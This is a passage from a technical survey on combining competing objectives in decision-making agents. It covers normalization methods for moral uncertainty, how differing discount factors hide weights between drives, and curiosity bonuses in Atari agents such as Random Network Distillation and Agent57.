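| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |

Both theories already have a range of 1, so range normalization leaves their values unchanged and option 1 wins. The standard deviation is about 0.42 for theory A and 0.5 for theory B. A's is smaller because A puts three options close together and one far away, whereas B splits the options into two equal groups. Dividing each theory's values by its standard deviation therefore stretches A's values more than B's, and option 4 wins. In this example the two methods disagree only when the credence in A is between about 48 and 53 percent.

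Giving two theories equal ranges can make a choice depend on a theory that has very little credence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 1 percent credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad under the first theory as the full distance between those extremes is under the second. Saving a family of four is worth about a five-billionth of that distance, so Sophie must not lie. The same would hold if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001 percent.

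Giving the theories equal variance shrinks the scale of the one that sorts options into two groups and stretches the scale of the one with rare extremes, which helps Sophie's family. Whether it helps enough depends on how rare the extremes are. If one option in a trillion lies at the utilitarian limits, those options alone give a standard deviation of about 10,000 lives. If the other theory forbids half of all options, lying is two standard deviations worse than telling the truth under that theory, while saving four people gains 0.0004 standard deviations under utilitarianism. Sophie therefore still tells the truth with 1 percent credence in the theory that forbids lying. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not work out the numbers for this case.

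They also offer two formal arguments. The first treats a theory's values for the four options as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Theories that value all options equally can't influence any decision, and they form a straight line. A theory's distance from that line can measure its say. This distance is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. (The published proof leaves out the square root, which doesn't affect comparisons because it is the same for every theory.) In the example, A's distance is 0.84 and B's is 1, so B has more say when their ranges are equal.

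This argument relies on straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning supports range normalization. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, the reasoning supports equalizing the average distance from the median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

Their second argument concerns how much a theory gains, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in its credence. The increase can matter only if it reverses the order of two options, and the chance of this is proportional to the gap between the theory's values for them. The gain from a reversal is also that gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected gain means equalizing the variance.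 If only the chance of a reversal counts, the statistic to equalize is the average gap.

Variance is the only statistic that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is best. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, says that "in a certain sense, this work failed" to single out one normalization.

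### What normalization does to the stakes

Sepielli made a different objection to Lockhart in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006). Treating theories equally in every decision ignores the possibility that a decision matters enormously under one theory and hardly at all under another. Fairness doesn't seem to justify this, because theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly.

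MacAskill and colleagues reply that the objection assumes a common unit. It makes sense to say that the stakes are generally higher under one theory than another only if the two can be compared, and in that case there is no need to normalize them. Ecoffet and Lehman accordingly suggest adding up any comparable theories first and holding a vote only among the rest.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that even a true comparison could be dangerous to follow. Suppose someone has 0.0001 percent credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and is otherwise certain of utilitarianism. If both theories value a life equally, that tiny credence is enough to rule out nearly every lie, even one that would save billions of people. Giving the theories equal say prevents this, although the three philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything from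 it about how theories truly compare.

These replies cover the overall stakes of a theory. Differences in stakes from one decision to the next can be measured without comparing theories, and losing them can lead to outcomes that are worse according to every theory. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone with 50 percent credence in each of two theories who is about to read a new argument. The argument will raise one credence, say to 60 percent, and lower the other to 40. The person then chooses between "up" and "down". Up is worth 5 under the theory that the argument favors and 1 under the other, and down is worth 4 under both.

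If the variance covers only the choice at hand, the two theories' votes are equally strong before they are weighted by credence, as always with two options. The theory with 60 percent credence then wins, so the person goes up whatever the argument turns out to be. Before the person reads the argument, both theories give this plan an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is worse than the certain 4 from always going down. Averaging the variance over both possible choices avoids the mistake here. Each theory then has one gap of 1 and one of 3, so the votes are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for up and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for down. Gustafsson argues that the problem nevertheless extends to variance normalization and other methods that avoid comparing theories.

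Leicht (2023) proposes giving each theory a fixed total of choice-worthiness to distribute over the options. The range can then differ between theories, which is meant to preserve some information about the stakes.

### Which options and states the variance covers

Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the agent can't reliably rule out the doomsday button by dropping any option that is worse than another under every theory, because even a tiny credence in a third theory that favors the button would bring it back.

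Variance normalization also depends on how the designer lists the options. In the four-option example, suppose the agent can carry out option 4 with its left hand or its right, and the designer lists these as two options. The standard deviations become 0.475 and 0.49, option 1 scores 2.25, and both versions of option 4 score 2.11. The choice changes from option 4 to option 1, although the agent can't do anything new. Range normalization picks option 1 with either list. A designer can prevent this change by giving each version half the weight of an ordinary option when computing the variance, but then the designer has to decide how much weight every option deserves.

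Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish narrow methods, which use only the options in the current decision, from broad ones, which use all the decisions someone might face. They prove that every narrow method can produce cyclic choices. When there are only two options, such a method picks the one favored by theories with more total credence, so it can pick B over A, C over B and A over C, just as a majority vote among three modules can.

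They therefore prefer the broad form, but it needs a probability for every option that might ever come up. They suggest using the probabilities the person would have assigned before seeing any evidence, because these stay fixed as the person learns. They accept that hardly anyone could calculate the result, but reply that they are defining the correct choice, not giving people a usable procedure. The designer of an agent can't give that reply, because the agent needs a procedure it can run.

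Ecoffet and Lehman's agent normalizes over the states it visits, so the result depends on its training. If X had run from 1 to 100 in the one-decision trolley world, the utilitarian σ would have been about 28.6, and an agent with equal credences would have let the trolley hit as many as 58 people rather than use the switch. The states also depend on the agent's behavior. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a small world in which the agent starts at a fork where one path is worth 100 under the first theory and 0 under the second, and the other path is the reverse. Each path leads to a state where the values of the theory that favors it are widely spread, which raises that theory's σ and weakens its vote. The agent then switches to the other path, where the same thing happens to the other theory, so training never settles. Ecoffet and Lehman expect that an agent able to choose each path half the time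 would settle, but they did not test one.

### Splitting a theory in two

The outcome of a rule for sharing influence may also depend on how the designer counts theories. Suppose deontology, with 40 percent credence, opposes using the switch, and utilitarianism, with 60 percent, favors it. Each theory has a budget equal to its credence, and casting n votes uses n² of that budget. Deontology can then cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and utilitarianism √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer instead splits deontology into two theories with 20 percent credence each, and both oppose using the switch, they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes together, so deontology wins.

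Ecoffet and Lehman give every theory the same budget and then multiply its votes by its credence. Splitting a theory with 40 percent credence into two halves with 20 percent each therefore doesn't change its total influence. Under the sum rule, by contrast, the copied wolf modules at the fork gained influence because each copy kept its full weight.

The protection is complete only if the two kinds of deontology have the same preferences. Suppose instead that each has a standard deviation of 1 and that their values are uncorrelated. Their average then has a standard deviation of only about 0.71. If the designer counts them as a single theory, normalization multiplies that average by 1.41, which gives deontology 41 percent more weight than counting them separately would.

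Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the statistics with an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, so splitting a theory does not change its total number of seats. Their preferred version builds on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ecoffet and Lehman warn against having an agent draw lots this way at every step. If a theory with 0.1 percent credence favors shutting down the internet forever, and the agent picks a theory at random, weighted by credence, for each decision, it has about a 63 percent chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 decisions.

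## Discount factors as hidden weights between two objectives

Variance voting rescales a module's learned values. Those values depend on the module's discount factor as well as its rewards, so two modules with identical rewards can have very different influence on the agent. Humphrys used one discount factor for all his drives, as did Dulberg and colleagues. Other agents use several, including one that explores video games with separate value heads for curiosity and game score. *Mixed Criteria*, a survey chapter by Feinberg and Shwartz, gives an engineering reason for using more than one. Interest rates determine how fast money loses value, while technical progress determines how fast computing power gets cheaper, so a plan that involves both needs two unrelated discount factors.

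If an agent adds the Q-values of a food drive with γ = 0.9 and a shelter drive with γ = 0.99, and both drives have rewards of 1, the relative weight of the drives depends on the decision. For some decisions, shelter counts ten times as much as food, which matches the ratio of their horizons (100 and 10 steps). For others, food counts more.

### Losing a reward and waiting for it

If an action permanently ends a reward of 1 per step, the loss is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for food and 100 for shelter. But many actions only postpone a reward. A single reward that the agent will collect on the nth step is worth γⁿ⁻¹ now, so collecting it one step later costs

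γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ = γⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ)

Delaying a reward of 1 from the fifth step to the sixth lowers its discounted value by 0.066 for the food drive (γ = 0.9) and 0.0096 for the shelter drive (γ = 0.99), so food counts about seven times as much. For a reward on step n, the loss is (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹. The factor 1 − γ is ten times as large for food, but γⁿ⁻¹ shrinks faster for food, so each extra step of distance multiplies the shelter-to-food ratio by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. The loss is larger for shelter once 1.1ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than 10, which first happens at n = 26.

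| Effect of the action | Cost to the food drive (γ = 0.9) | Cost to the shelter drive (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Ends a reward of 1 per step for good | 10 | 100 |
| Interrupts it for the next ten steps | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| Interrupts it for one step | 1 | 1 |
| Loses a single reward due on step 5 | 0.656 | 0.961 |
| Delays a single reward due on step 5 by one step | 0.066 | 0.0096 |
| Delays a single reward due on step 26 by one step | 0.0072 | 0.0078 |
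| Delays a single reward due on step 50 by one step | 0.0006 | 0.0061 |
| Leaves a reward of 1 per step unchanged | 0 | 0 |

Like the constant bonus described earlier, a steady reward that no action affects adds 10 or 100 to a drive's Q-values but creates no action gap, so it doesn't change which action the sum rule selects.

The same agent can favor either drive at the same distances. Suppose food lies five steps to the left and shelter five steps to the right, and both stay where they are. Whichever the agent visits first, it reaches the other on step 15. Going to the food first is worth 0.656 + 0.869 = 1.525, and going to the shelter first is worth 0.961 + 0.229 = 1.190, so the agent goes left. If visiting one makes the other disappear, going to the food is worth 0.656 and going to the shelter is worth 0.961, so the agent goes right.

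A designer might multiply each drive's rewards by its own 1 − γ to cancel the effect of the horizon. A permanent reward of 1 per step then has a value of 1 for both drives. But the value lost by delaying a reward due on step 5 becomes 0.0066 for food and 0.0001 for shelter, a ratio of 68 instead of 7, and delay loses more value for shelter than for food only when the reward is due on step 50 or later. No fixed multiplier can remove the difference, because the ratio between the drives depends on how far away the reward is and whether the agent would lose it or only wait for it.

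### Gaps that shrink with distance

Discounting also changes how one drive's action gaps compare across states. At γ = 0.9, a one-step delay reduces the discounted reward by about 175 times as much when the reward is one step away as when it is 50 steps away. At γ = 0.99, the ratio is only 1.6. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) studies how this affects learning.

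A low discount factor helped in one small task, where the agent had 12 steps to collect a small object and a large one. With a high discount factor, the agent took the longer route to the large object first and ran out of time. With a low one, it went to the small object first and collected both.

Van Seijen and colleagues' main test was a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end, where moving left was always the best action. An agent that stored a separate value for every state learned to move left at any discount factor. When neighboring states shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, performance collapsed below a certain discount factor. A common explanation was that low discount factors make the action gaps too small, so the researchers multiplied the rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times as large. This hardly changed the results, and neither did adding 100 to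 all the values, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values.

Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the harm comes from the difference in gap size between states. They suspect that training on squared errors produces errors of similar size everywhere, which would hide the smallest gaps, but say this needs more experiments. To fix the problem, they learn the logarithm of each value. A reward of 1 on the nth step has the value γⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is (n − 1) × ln γ, so each step of delay changes the learned quantity by the same amount, however far away the reward is. The method adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

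The remedy solved the chain at every discount factor tested. On six Atari games used for tuning, the best discount factor was 0.96 with the logarithm and 0.99 for the standard agent. Much lower values, such as 0.1 and 0.5, did not improve overall performance on those games.

For the agent with food and shelter drives, making the food rewards larger would therefore probably not help a network learn the food values of distant states, but learning the logarithms of those values might. The agent would still have to convert the logarithms back before adding the drives' values together, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the values, which is a different arbitration rule. Van Seijen and colleagues do convert back, so the costs in the table stay the same and only the learning improves.

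### Weights that compound

Discount factors also shift the balance between drives as time passes. In a simpler world, the agent can either eat, for a food reward of 1, or repair its shelter, for a shelter reward of 0.2, at every step. Nothing else changes. Eating forever is worth 10, and repairing forever is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20.

Judged from the start, the best plan is to eat for 17 steps and then repair forever, which collects 8.3 + 16.9 = 25.2. After t steps, a meal counts 0.9ᵗ and a repair counts 0.2 × 0.99ᵗ, so the weight of shelter relative to food grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, or 117 over 50 steps. Eating is better until 1.1ᵗ passes 5, which happens at t = 17.

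Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) studied such sums in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*. They showed that a stationary policy, one that behaves the same way whenever it is in the same state, may not come close to the best result. In this example the state never changes, so a stationary agent eats with some fixed probability p at every step and collects 10p + 20(1 − p), which is at most 20. They also proved that with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that depends on the step number at first and becomes stationary after some number of steps.

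*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007), a student report, reviews this theory. After a finite number of steps, every action the policy takes must also be optimal for the most patient objective alone, and less patient objectives only break ties. The number of steps depends on the smallest loss that a wrong action can cause the most patient objective and on how much the totals for the other objectives can vary. For example, if the smallest possible loss for shelter is 0.0096 and the food total can vary by at most 10, then from step 73 on the agent accepts no loss of shelter for any amount of food.

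Carmon also describes how to turn the problem back into an ordinary one, with a single discount factor, by including the step number t in the state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent then maximizes the shelter reward plus (0.9/0.99)ᵗ times the food reward. This makes the hidden weight visible, since the designer would have to write down that food loses about 9 percent of its importance at each step.

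Whether that is sensible depends on why the discount factors differ. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the same expected total reward as a world with a 10 percent chance of ending after each step. Shwartz's *Death and Discounting* shows that a sum with several discount factors generally describes a process with partial information, not one with several time scales. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent either in a world with only food rewards and a 10 percent chance of ending at each step, or in one with only shelter rewards and a 1 percent chance. The agent never sees the coin or its rewards. For each step it survives, the odds that it is in the shelter world grow by a factor of 1.1, so it should care less and less about food. This reasoning doesn't apply if a designer chose 0.9 because meals are usually close by.

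### Weights that reset at every step

When an agent adds up its modules' Q-values, the drives' weights are equal again at every decision, because each Q-value discounts from the present step. In the world of meals and repairs, the agent's best plan at the start is to eat for 17 steps and then repair. After 17 steps, a meal is again worth 1 and a repair 0.2, so the best plan is again to eat for 17 steps and then repair. The agent therefore eats forever and collects 10, half of what it would have collected by repairing from the first step.

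Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, calls this kind of plan reversal the "Procrastinator's Peril". More accurate learning does not prevent it. Modules that learn by Sarsa will correctly predict that the agent keeps eating, but at each step one repair would bring 0.2 instead of 1 and change nothing afterwards, so the sum rule still chooses the meal. Russell and Zimdars's guarantee for the sum rule doesn't apply because it covers modules that split a single overall reward.

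### Why no Markovian reward can combine the drives

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Pitis proved that no Markovian reward can consistently combine Markovian objectives whose discount factors differ. The theorem rests on these assumptions about preferences between plans:

- Each objective has consistent preferences of its own, which a Markovian reward and a discount factor can represent.
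- The agent's combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for gambles.
- The combined preferences are dynamically consistent. If two plans start with the same action, the agent ranks what is left of them the same way before and after taking that action.
- The combined preferences depend on the current state, and the way the agent got there makes no difference.
- If all the objectives agree about two plans, so does the agent.

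Unanimity and the axioms for gambles together force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. The weights may depend on the state, so write w_F(s) for food and w_S(s) for shelter. Now suppose an action leads from state s to state s′. Before the action, the agent weighs the food that will come after it by w_F(s) × 0.9 and the shelter by w_S(s) × 0.99. After the action, it weighs them by w_F(s′) and w_S(s′). It will rank the remaining plans the same way both times only if the ratio of the weights is the same, which means

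w_S(s′)/w_F(s′) = 1.1 × w_S(s)/w_F(s)

If the action leads back to the same state, as eating does in the example, the ratio has to equal 1.1 times itself, which is impossible if both weights are positive. The same contradiction arises when a short route and a long one lead to the same state, because the two routes require different ratios there. Avoiding the contradiction requires giving one drive zero weight, using equal discount factors, or dropping one of the assumptions.

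Pitis drops the requirement that the combined preferences depend only on the current state. The agent also stores a current weight for each objective and multiplies it by that objective's discount factor at every step. It then carries out its original plan, so in the example it eats for 17 steps and switches to repairs. With constant discount factors, this gives the same result as Carmon's step counter. If the discount factors vary between states, a counter is not enough, because the weights depend on which states the agent has passed through.

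The drawback is first-period dictatorship, which Pitis discusses, in which the trade-off at the first step governs all later ones. Two agents switched on 50 steps apart will behave differently in the same state, because the older one gives shelter 117 times as much relative weight as the newer one does. The designer also has to choose the starting weights, which the theorem does not specify.

### The same conflict among people

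Economists face this problem with households and governments. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose whatever gives the larger sum of their discounted utilities. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15, but when the day comes they face the original choice and take the 10.

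Jackson and Yariv call this present bias, and prove that it occurs in every weighted sum that gives positive weight to people with different discount factors. It occurs because the compounding described above makes the most patient person dominate comparisons in the distant future but not those in the present. If the group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers often use to describe human impatience. Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person with several motives may be inconsistent for the same reason.

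Their more general theorem also covers ways of combining preferences other than weighted sums. If a smooth collective utility function respects unanimity and is time consistent, it must follow one person's preferences alone. In their laboratory experiments, participants chose streams of payments for other people, who had different discount factors. About three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent. The planners didn't have to follow a formula, and about two thirds also seemed to care about inequality, so the result does not depend on people adding up utilities exactly.

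The theorem does not contradict Pitis's remedy, which is consistent and gives both drives some weight, because Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency requires the group to rank streams of consumption the same way whenever the streams start. Millner and Heal argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this definition conflates sticking to plans with time invariance, the requirement that the group's preferences look the same from every date. A group can stick to its plans without time invariance, as it does when its weights compound. Millner and Heal add that if individuals discount in the standard way, their observed choices do not show which property the group should keep.

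### What a designer can do instead

The simplest remedy is to use the same discount factor for every drive and adjust the reward sizes, as Humphrys did. This removes plan reversal from a weighted sum, but leaves a drive with a horizon that is too long or too short. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) state in *It's a matter of timescale* that the standard definition of a multi-objective problem already has a single discount factor for all objectives. They argue that the field still lacks methods for problems in which harm accumulates over several time scales at once.

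Their example is a small company that assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances. A day's dose becomes seriously harmful at around 25 units, and a month's total at around 400. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives about 17.5 units a day, and the other two would receive about 28 and 56. If the company considers only daily doses, the most skilled worker should do that task every day, but that worker's total over 30 days is then 525 units. Sharing the task lowers that total but exposes a colleague to more than 25 units on some days. A daily rule and a monthly rule therefore lead to different schedules, even though both concern the same doses.

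A designer can also keep the different discount factors and look for a plan that the agent will actually follow. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) treats each time step as a separate decision maker with its own discount factor and looks for an equilibrium, in which none of them gains by deviating. In the example of meals and repairs, this gives a consistent plan but doesn't help much. If the decision makers at other steps don't react, each one gains 0.8 by eating instead of repairing, so they all eat and the total is 10 again.

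There is little evidence on how much time inconsistency hurts a learning agent's performance. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* describes an agent that approximates hyperbolic discounting with familiar learning methods, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a time-consistent method outperformed that approach. Both papers study general ways of discounting rewards, not drives that compete for control, so the gain from time consistency could be larger or smaller for an agent with a food drive and a shelter drive.

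## Curiosity and game score in one exploring agent

The food and shelter rewards stayed the same size throughout training, but a curiosity reward changes size because it depends on what the agent has already seen. Designers add one when the task's own rewards are too rare to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles, the rewards are hundreds of steps apart. An agent that moves at random finds the first key only once every few hundred thousand steps.

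A bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. Researchers call the game score the extrinsic reward. They call the bonus, which the agent computes for itself, the intrinsic reward. The usual recipe adds the two:

total reward = score reward + β × bonus

The coefficient β sets how many points a unit of novelty is worth. The simplest bonus, based on visit counts, is 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, which is 1 for the first visit, 0.1 for the hundredth and 0.01 for the ten-thousandth. If β stays at 1, a game reward of 1 equals the bonus for visiting one new state early in training, but later it equals the combined bonus from 100 visits to states the agent has already seen about ten thousand times.

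### How Random Network Distillation computes the bonus

Counting fails when nearly every screen is slightly different from all earlier ones. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a prediction error. They use two neural networks that both receive the current screen x. The target network f has random parameters that never change, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce that list for the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the squared distance between the two lists:

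bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor is accurate on screens similar to those it has trained on, so familiar screens give the agent little curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. The more examples of a digit the predictor had trained on, the smaller its error was on new images of that digit.

Rewarding errors in predicting the next screen would be a more obvious choice, but random events would then earn a bonus forever. An agent rewarded this way could spend all its time watching television static. Burda and colleagues tried this kind of bonus on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's last move at random. The agent averaged 400 points and ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict which side of the boundary it would land on.

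The prediction error has no natural unit, and its size varies between games and over time. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which are discounted sums of the bonus. This division cancels the bonus's scale, as in variance voting.

The faster the estimate adapts, the more this cancels the fading. An estimate that tracked the latest returns exactly would keep the bonus at full strength even in a game the agent had explored completely. In these experiments, the bonus still disappeared over time. How long it lasts depends on how fast the predictor learns, so Burda and colleagues held that speed constant when they trained on more copies of the game at once. With 128 copies, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience.

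### Two value heads and two horizons

The agent has one value head for the score and one for the curiosity bonus, and adds their estimates. Burda and colleagues wanted to handle the end of a game differently for each reward. Suppose a difficult jump may lead to a secret room but will probably end the game. If curiosity rewards stopped at "game over", the agent would be too cautious to try the jump, so the curiosity return continues into the next game. The score return has to stop at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

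Separate heads also allow separate discount factors, which default to 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for curiosity. The score reward has a coefficient of 2 and the curiosity bonus a coefficient of 1. Each score reward is clipped to between −1 and 1.

Together, these numbers determine how score rewards trade off against curiosity. At a discount factor of 0.999, a score reward of 1 that is 300 steps away counts as 2 × 0.74 = 1.48. At 0.99, it would count as 0.10. Curiosity returns have a standard deviation of about 1 after normalization, so the distant reward outweighs an ordinary difference in curiosity at 0.999 but has little effect at 0.99.

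### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

Raising the discount factor for the game score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising curiosity's to 0.999 as well made it worse. A longer horizon gives curiosity more weight by making its returns larger, but this can't fully explain the second result, because normalizing the returns cancels much of the effect. The evidence is also weak, since the curves average only five runs, and when Burda and colleagues ran the best setting ten more times, they found a large discrepancy. They suggest that a few early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, largely determine the results.

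Other ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, gave these results:

- Without any game score, the agent still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run found 21, and four runs out of five reached a best score of 6,700.
- Letting the curiosity return continue past the end of a game increased the number of rooms found but hardly changed the average score.
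- When both returns stopped at the end of a game, two value heads did no better than one, contrary to what Burda and colleagues expected.
- With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, the average score reached 10,070. A longer run with only 32 copies averaged 7,570, and one of its agents visited all 24 rooms.

None of these ablations varied the coefficients of 2 and 1. The main comparison used six games with rare rewards, and the agent without a bonus used the same learning algorithm:

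| Game | With the bonus | Without the bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |

Curiosity thus made a large difference in three games and almost none in the others. Once the agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often began to do dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspect that such moments keep earning a bonus because they are rare in the agent's experience.

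### Too much curiosity and too little

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and each key can open any door but works only once. The agent must open the last two doors to finish the level, so it has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them earns points immediately. The agent rarely did so. Burda and colleagues explain that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

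A larger coefficient β can make the agent ignore the score. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Agent57*, using an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin. Taking the coin earns 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. Suppose the agent is next to the coin with 100 steps left, and can reach a new square at every step for a bonus of 1, multiplied by β. At a discount factor of 0.99, exploring for the rest of the episode is worth about 63β, so the agent gets more reward by leaving the coin once β exceeds about 0.016. If the coin did not end the episode, the agent could take it and keep exploring, and β would matter much less.

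Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a map with a goal at the top that pays 1 for each step the agent spends there. Objects in a corridor at the bottom change places in every episode, so the agent keeps earning a curiosity bonus for seeing them. An agent trained with this bonus often stayed in the corridor and collected less reward from the goal than an agent trained on the score alone. Across 61 Atari games, a run with the bonus had about a 49 percent chance of outscoring a run without it, with gains in some games and losses in others.

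The useful range for β can be narrow. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* reports that the best β in its 2026 tests was 0.03, and that two different network designs collapsed at 0.1. In a variant of the task with penalties, agents with a bonus reached the goal within a few thousand steps, while agents without one never reached it in 20 million. One type of bonus worked even though it was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so comparing reward sizes doesn't reliably predict which β will help.

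### Never Give Up and Agent57

Researchers at DeepMind tried to avoid settling on one coefficient. Their first agent, described in *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), learns 32 policies at once in a shared network, with coefficients (β) from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 optimizes only the game score, and the researchers use it to measure performance. The others explore, and what they learn about the game improves the shared network.

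The agent stores the situations it meets in a memory that it empties at the start of every episode, and it earns a bonus for situations unlike those in the memory. It can therefore earn a bonus for the same room again in each new episode. A second factor, based on Random Network Distillation, multiplies this bonus by between 1 and 5 and falls to 1 as the game becomes familiar. Because the bonus never disappears, the agent also needs a policy without it.

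Pong illustrates this need. The same base agent averaged 21.0 points without a bonus. A version with a single policy at β = 0.3 averaged −9.4, about the same as a 32-policy agent that received no score reward (−8.4). A 32-policy agent that did receive the score reward averaged 19.6.

The designer still has to choose the largest coefficient. Average scores over three runs for three choices were:

| Game | Largest β = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
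|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.3 | 19.6 | 16.8 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 6,900 | 10,400 | 11,300 |
| Pitfall! | 3,300 | 8,400 | 1,300 |
| Private Eye | 40,600 | 100,000 | 44,500 |
| Solaris | 6,400 | 4,900 | 5,500 |
| Venture | 2,300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The value 0.3 was best on average across the three hardest games on which the researchers tuned the agent, but it was the worst of the three values in Solaris and Venture. The gap in Private Eye looks bigger than it is, because beyond 40,000 points it comes mostly from two rewards of about 30,000 each. Badia and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's conclusion that the right coefficient depends on the scale of the game's own rewards.

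Agent57, their next agent, makes two relevant changes. It estimates the score and the bonus with two separate neural networks and combines them only when it compares actions:

Q(s, a) = Q_score(s, a) + β × Q_bonus(s, a)

Training a separate network for each reward is equivalent in theory to training one network on the combined reward. In practice, though, each network can adapt to the size and noise of its own reward, so a large bonus no longer distorts the score estimates. In the coin room, the policy with β = 0 learned to fetch the coin over a much wider range of bonus scales. Removing the separate networks cut Agent57's performance on ten difficult games by more than 20 percent. However, β still determines how much the bonus affects the choice of action.

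The second change is a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and shifts towards those that have given the highest rewards. Here the options are 32 pairs of a coefficient and a discount factor, which ranges from 0.99 to 0.9999. The bandit picks a pair at the start of each episode and receives the undiscounted game score as its reward at the end. It uses only recent episodes, because the best pair changes as the agent learns. In James Bond, Agent57 moved from exploratory policies with shorter horizons to score-seeking ones with longer horizons. In Skiing, where the reward arrives only at the end of a run, it soon settled on a very high discount factor. A fixed discount factor of 0.9999 would also have worked in Skiing, but it made learning unstable across the full set of games.

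Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, though it needed 78 billion frames to do so in Skiing. Never Give Up beat the benchmark on 51 games. The reported scores are the best averages reached during training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* describes a more efficient successor from 2022, which scored about 84,000 in Alien after one billion frames, compared with about 3,000 for Agent57.

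The game score sets the priority in Agent57, much as a separate reward did for Arbi-Q's arbitrator. Novelty affects the bandit's choices only if it leads to points in the same episode. Before any policy has scored, all 32 pairs return zero, so the bandit has no basis for preferring one. In Pitfall!, for instance, Never Give Up crossed 14 rooms before its first reward. The bandit can also choose only from the designer's list of pairs.

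### The score as a constraint

Chen and colleagues give the score strict priority in their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). The agent maximizes score plus bonus, on the condition that it earns as much score as the best policy trained on the score alone. Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the agent trains a second policy on the score alone and uses it for comparison. The curious policy then maximizes

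(1 + α) × score reward + bonus

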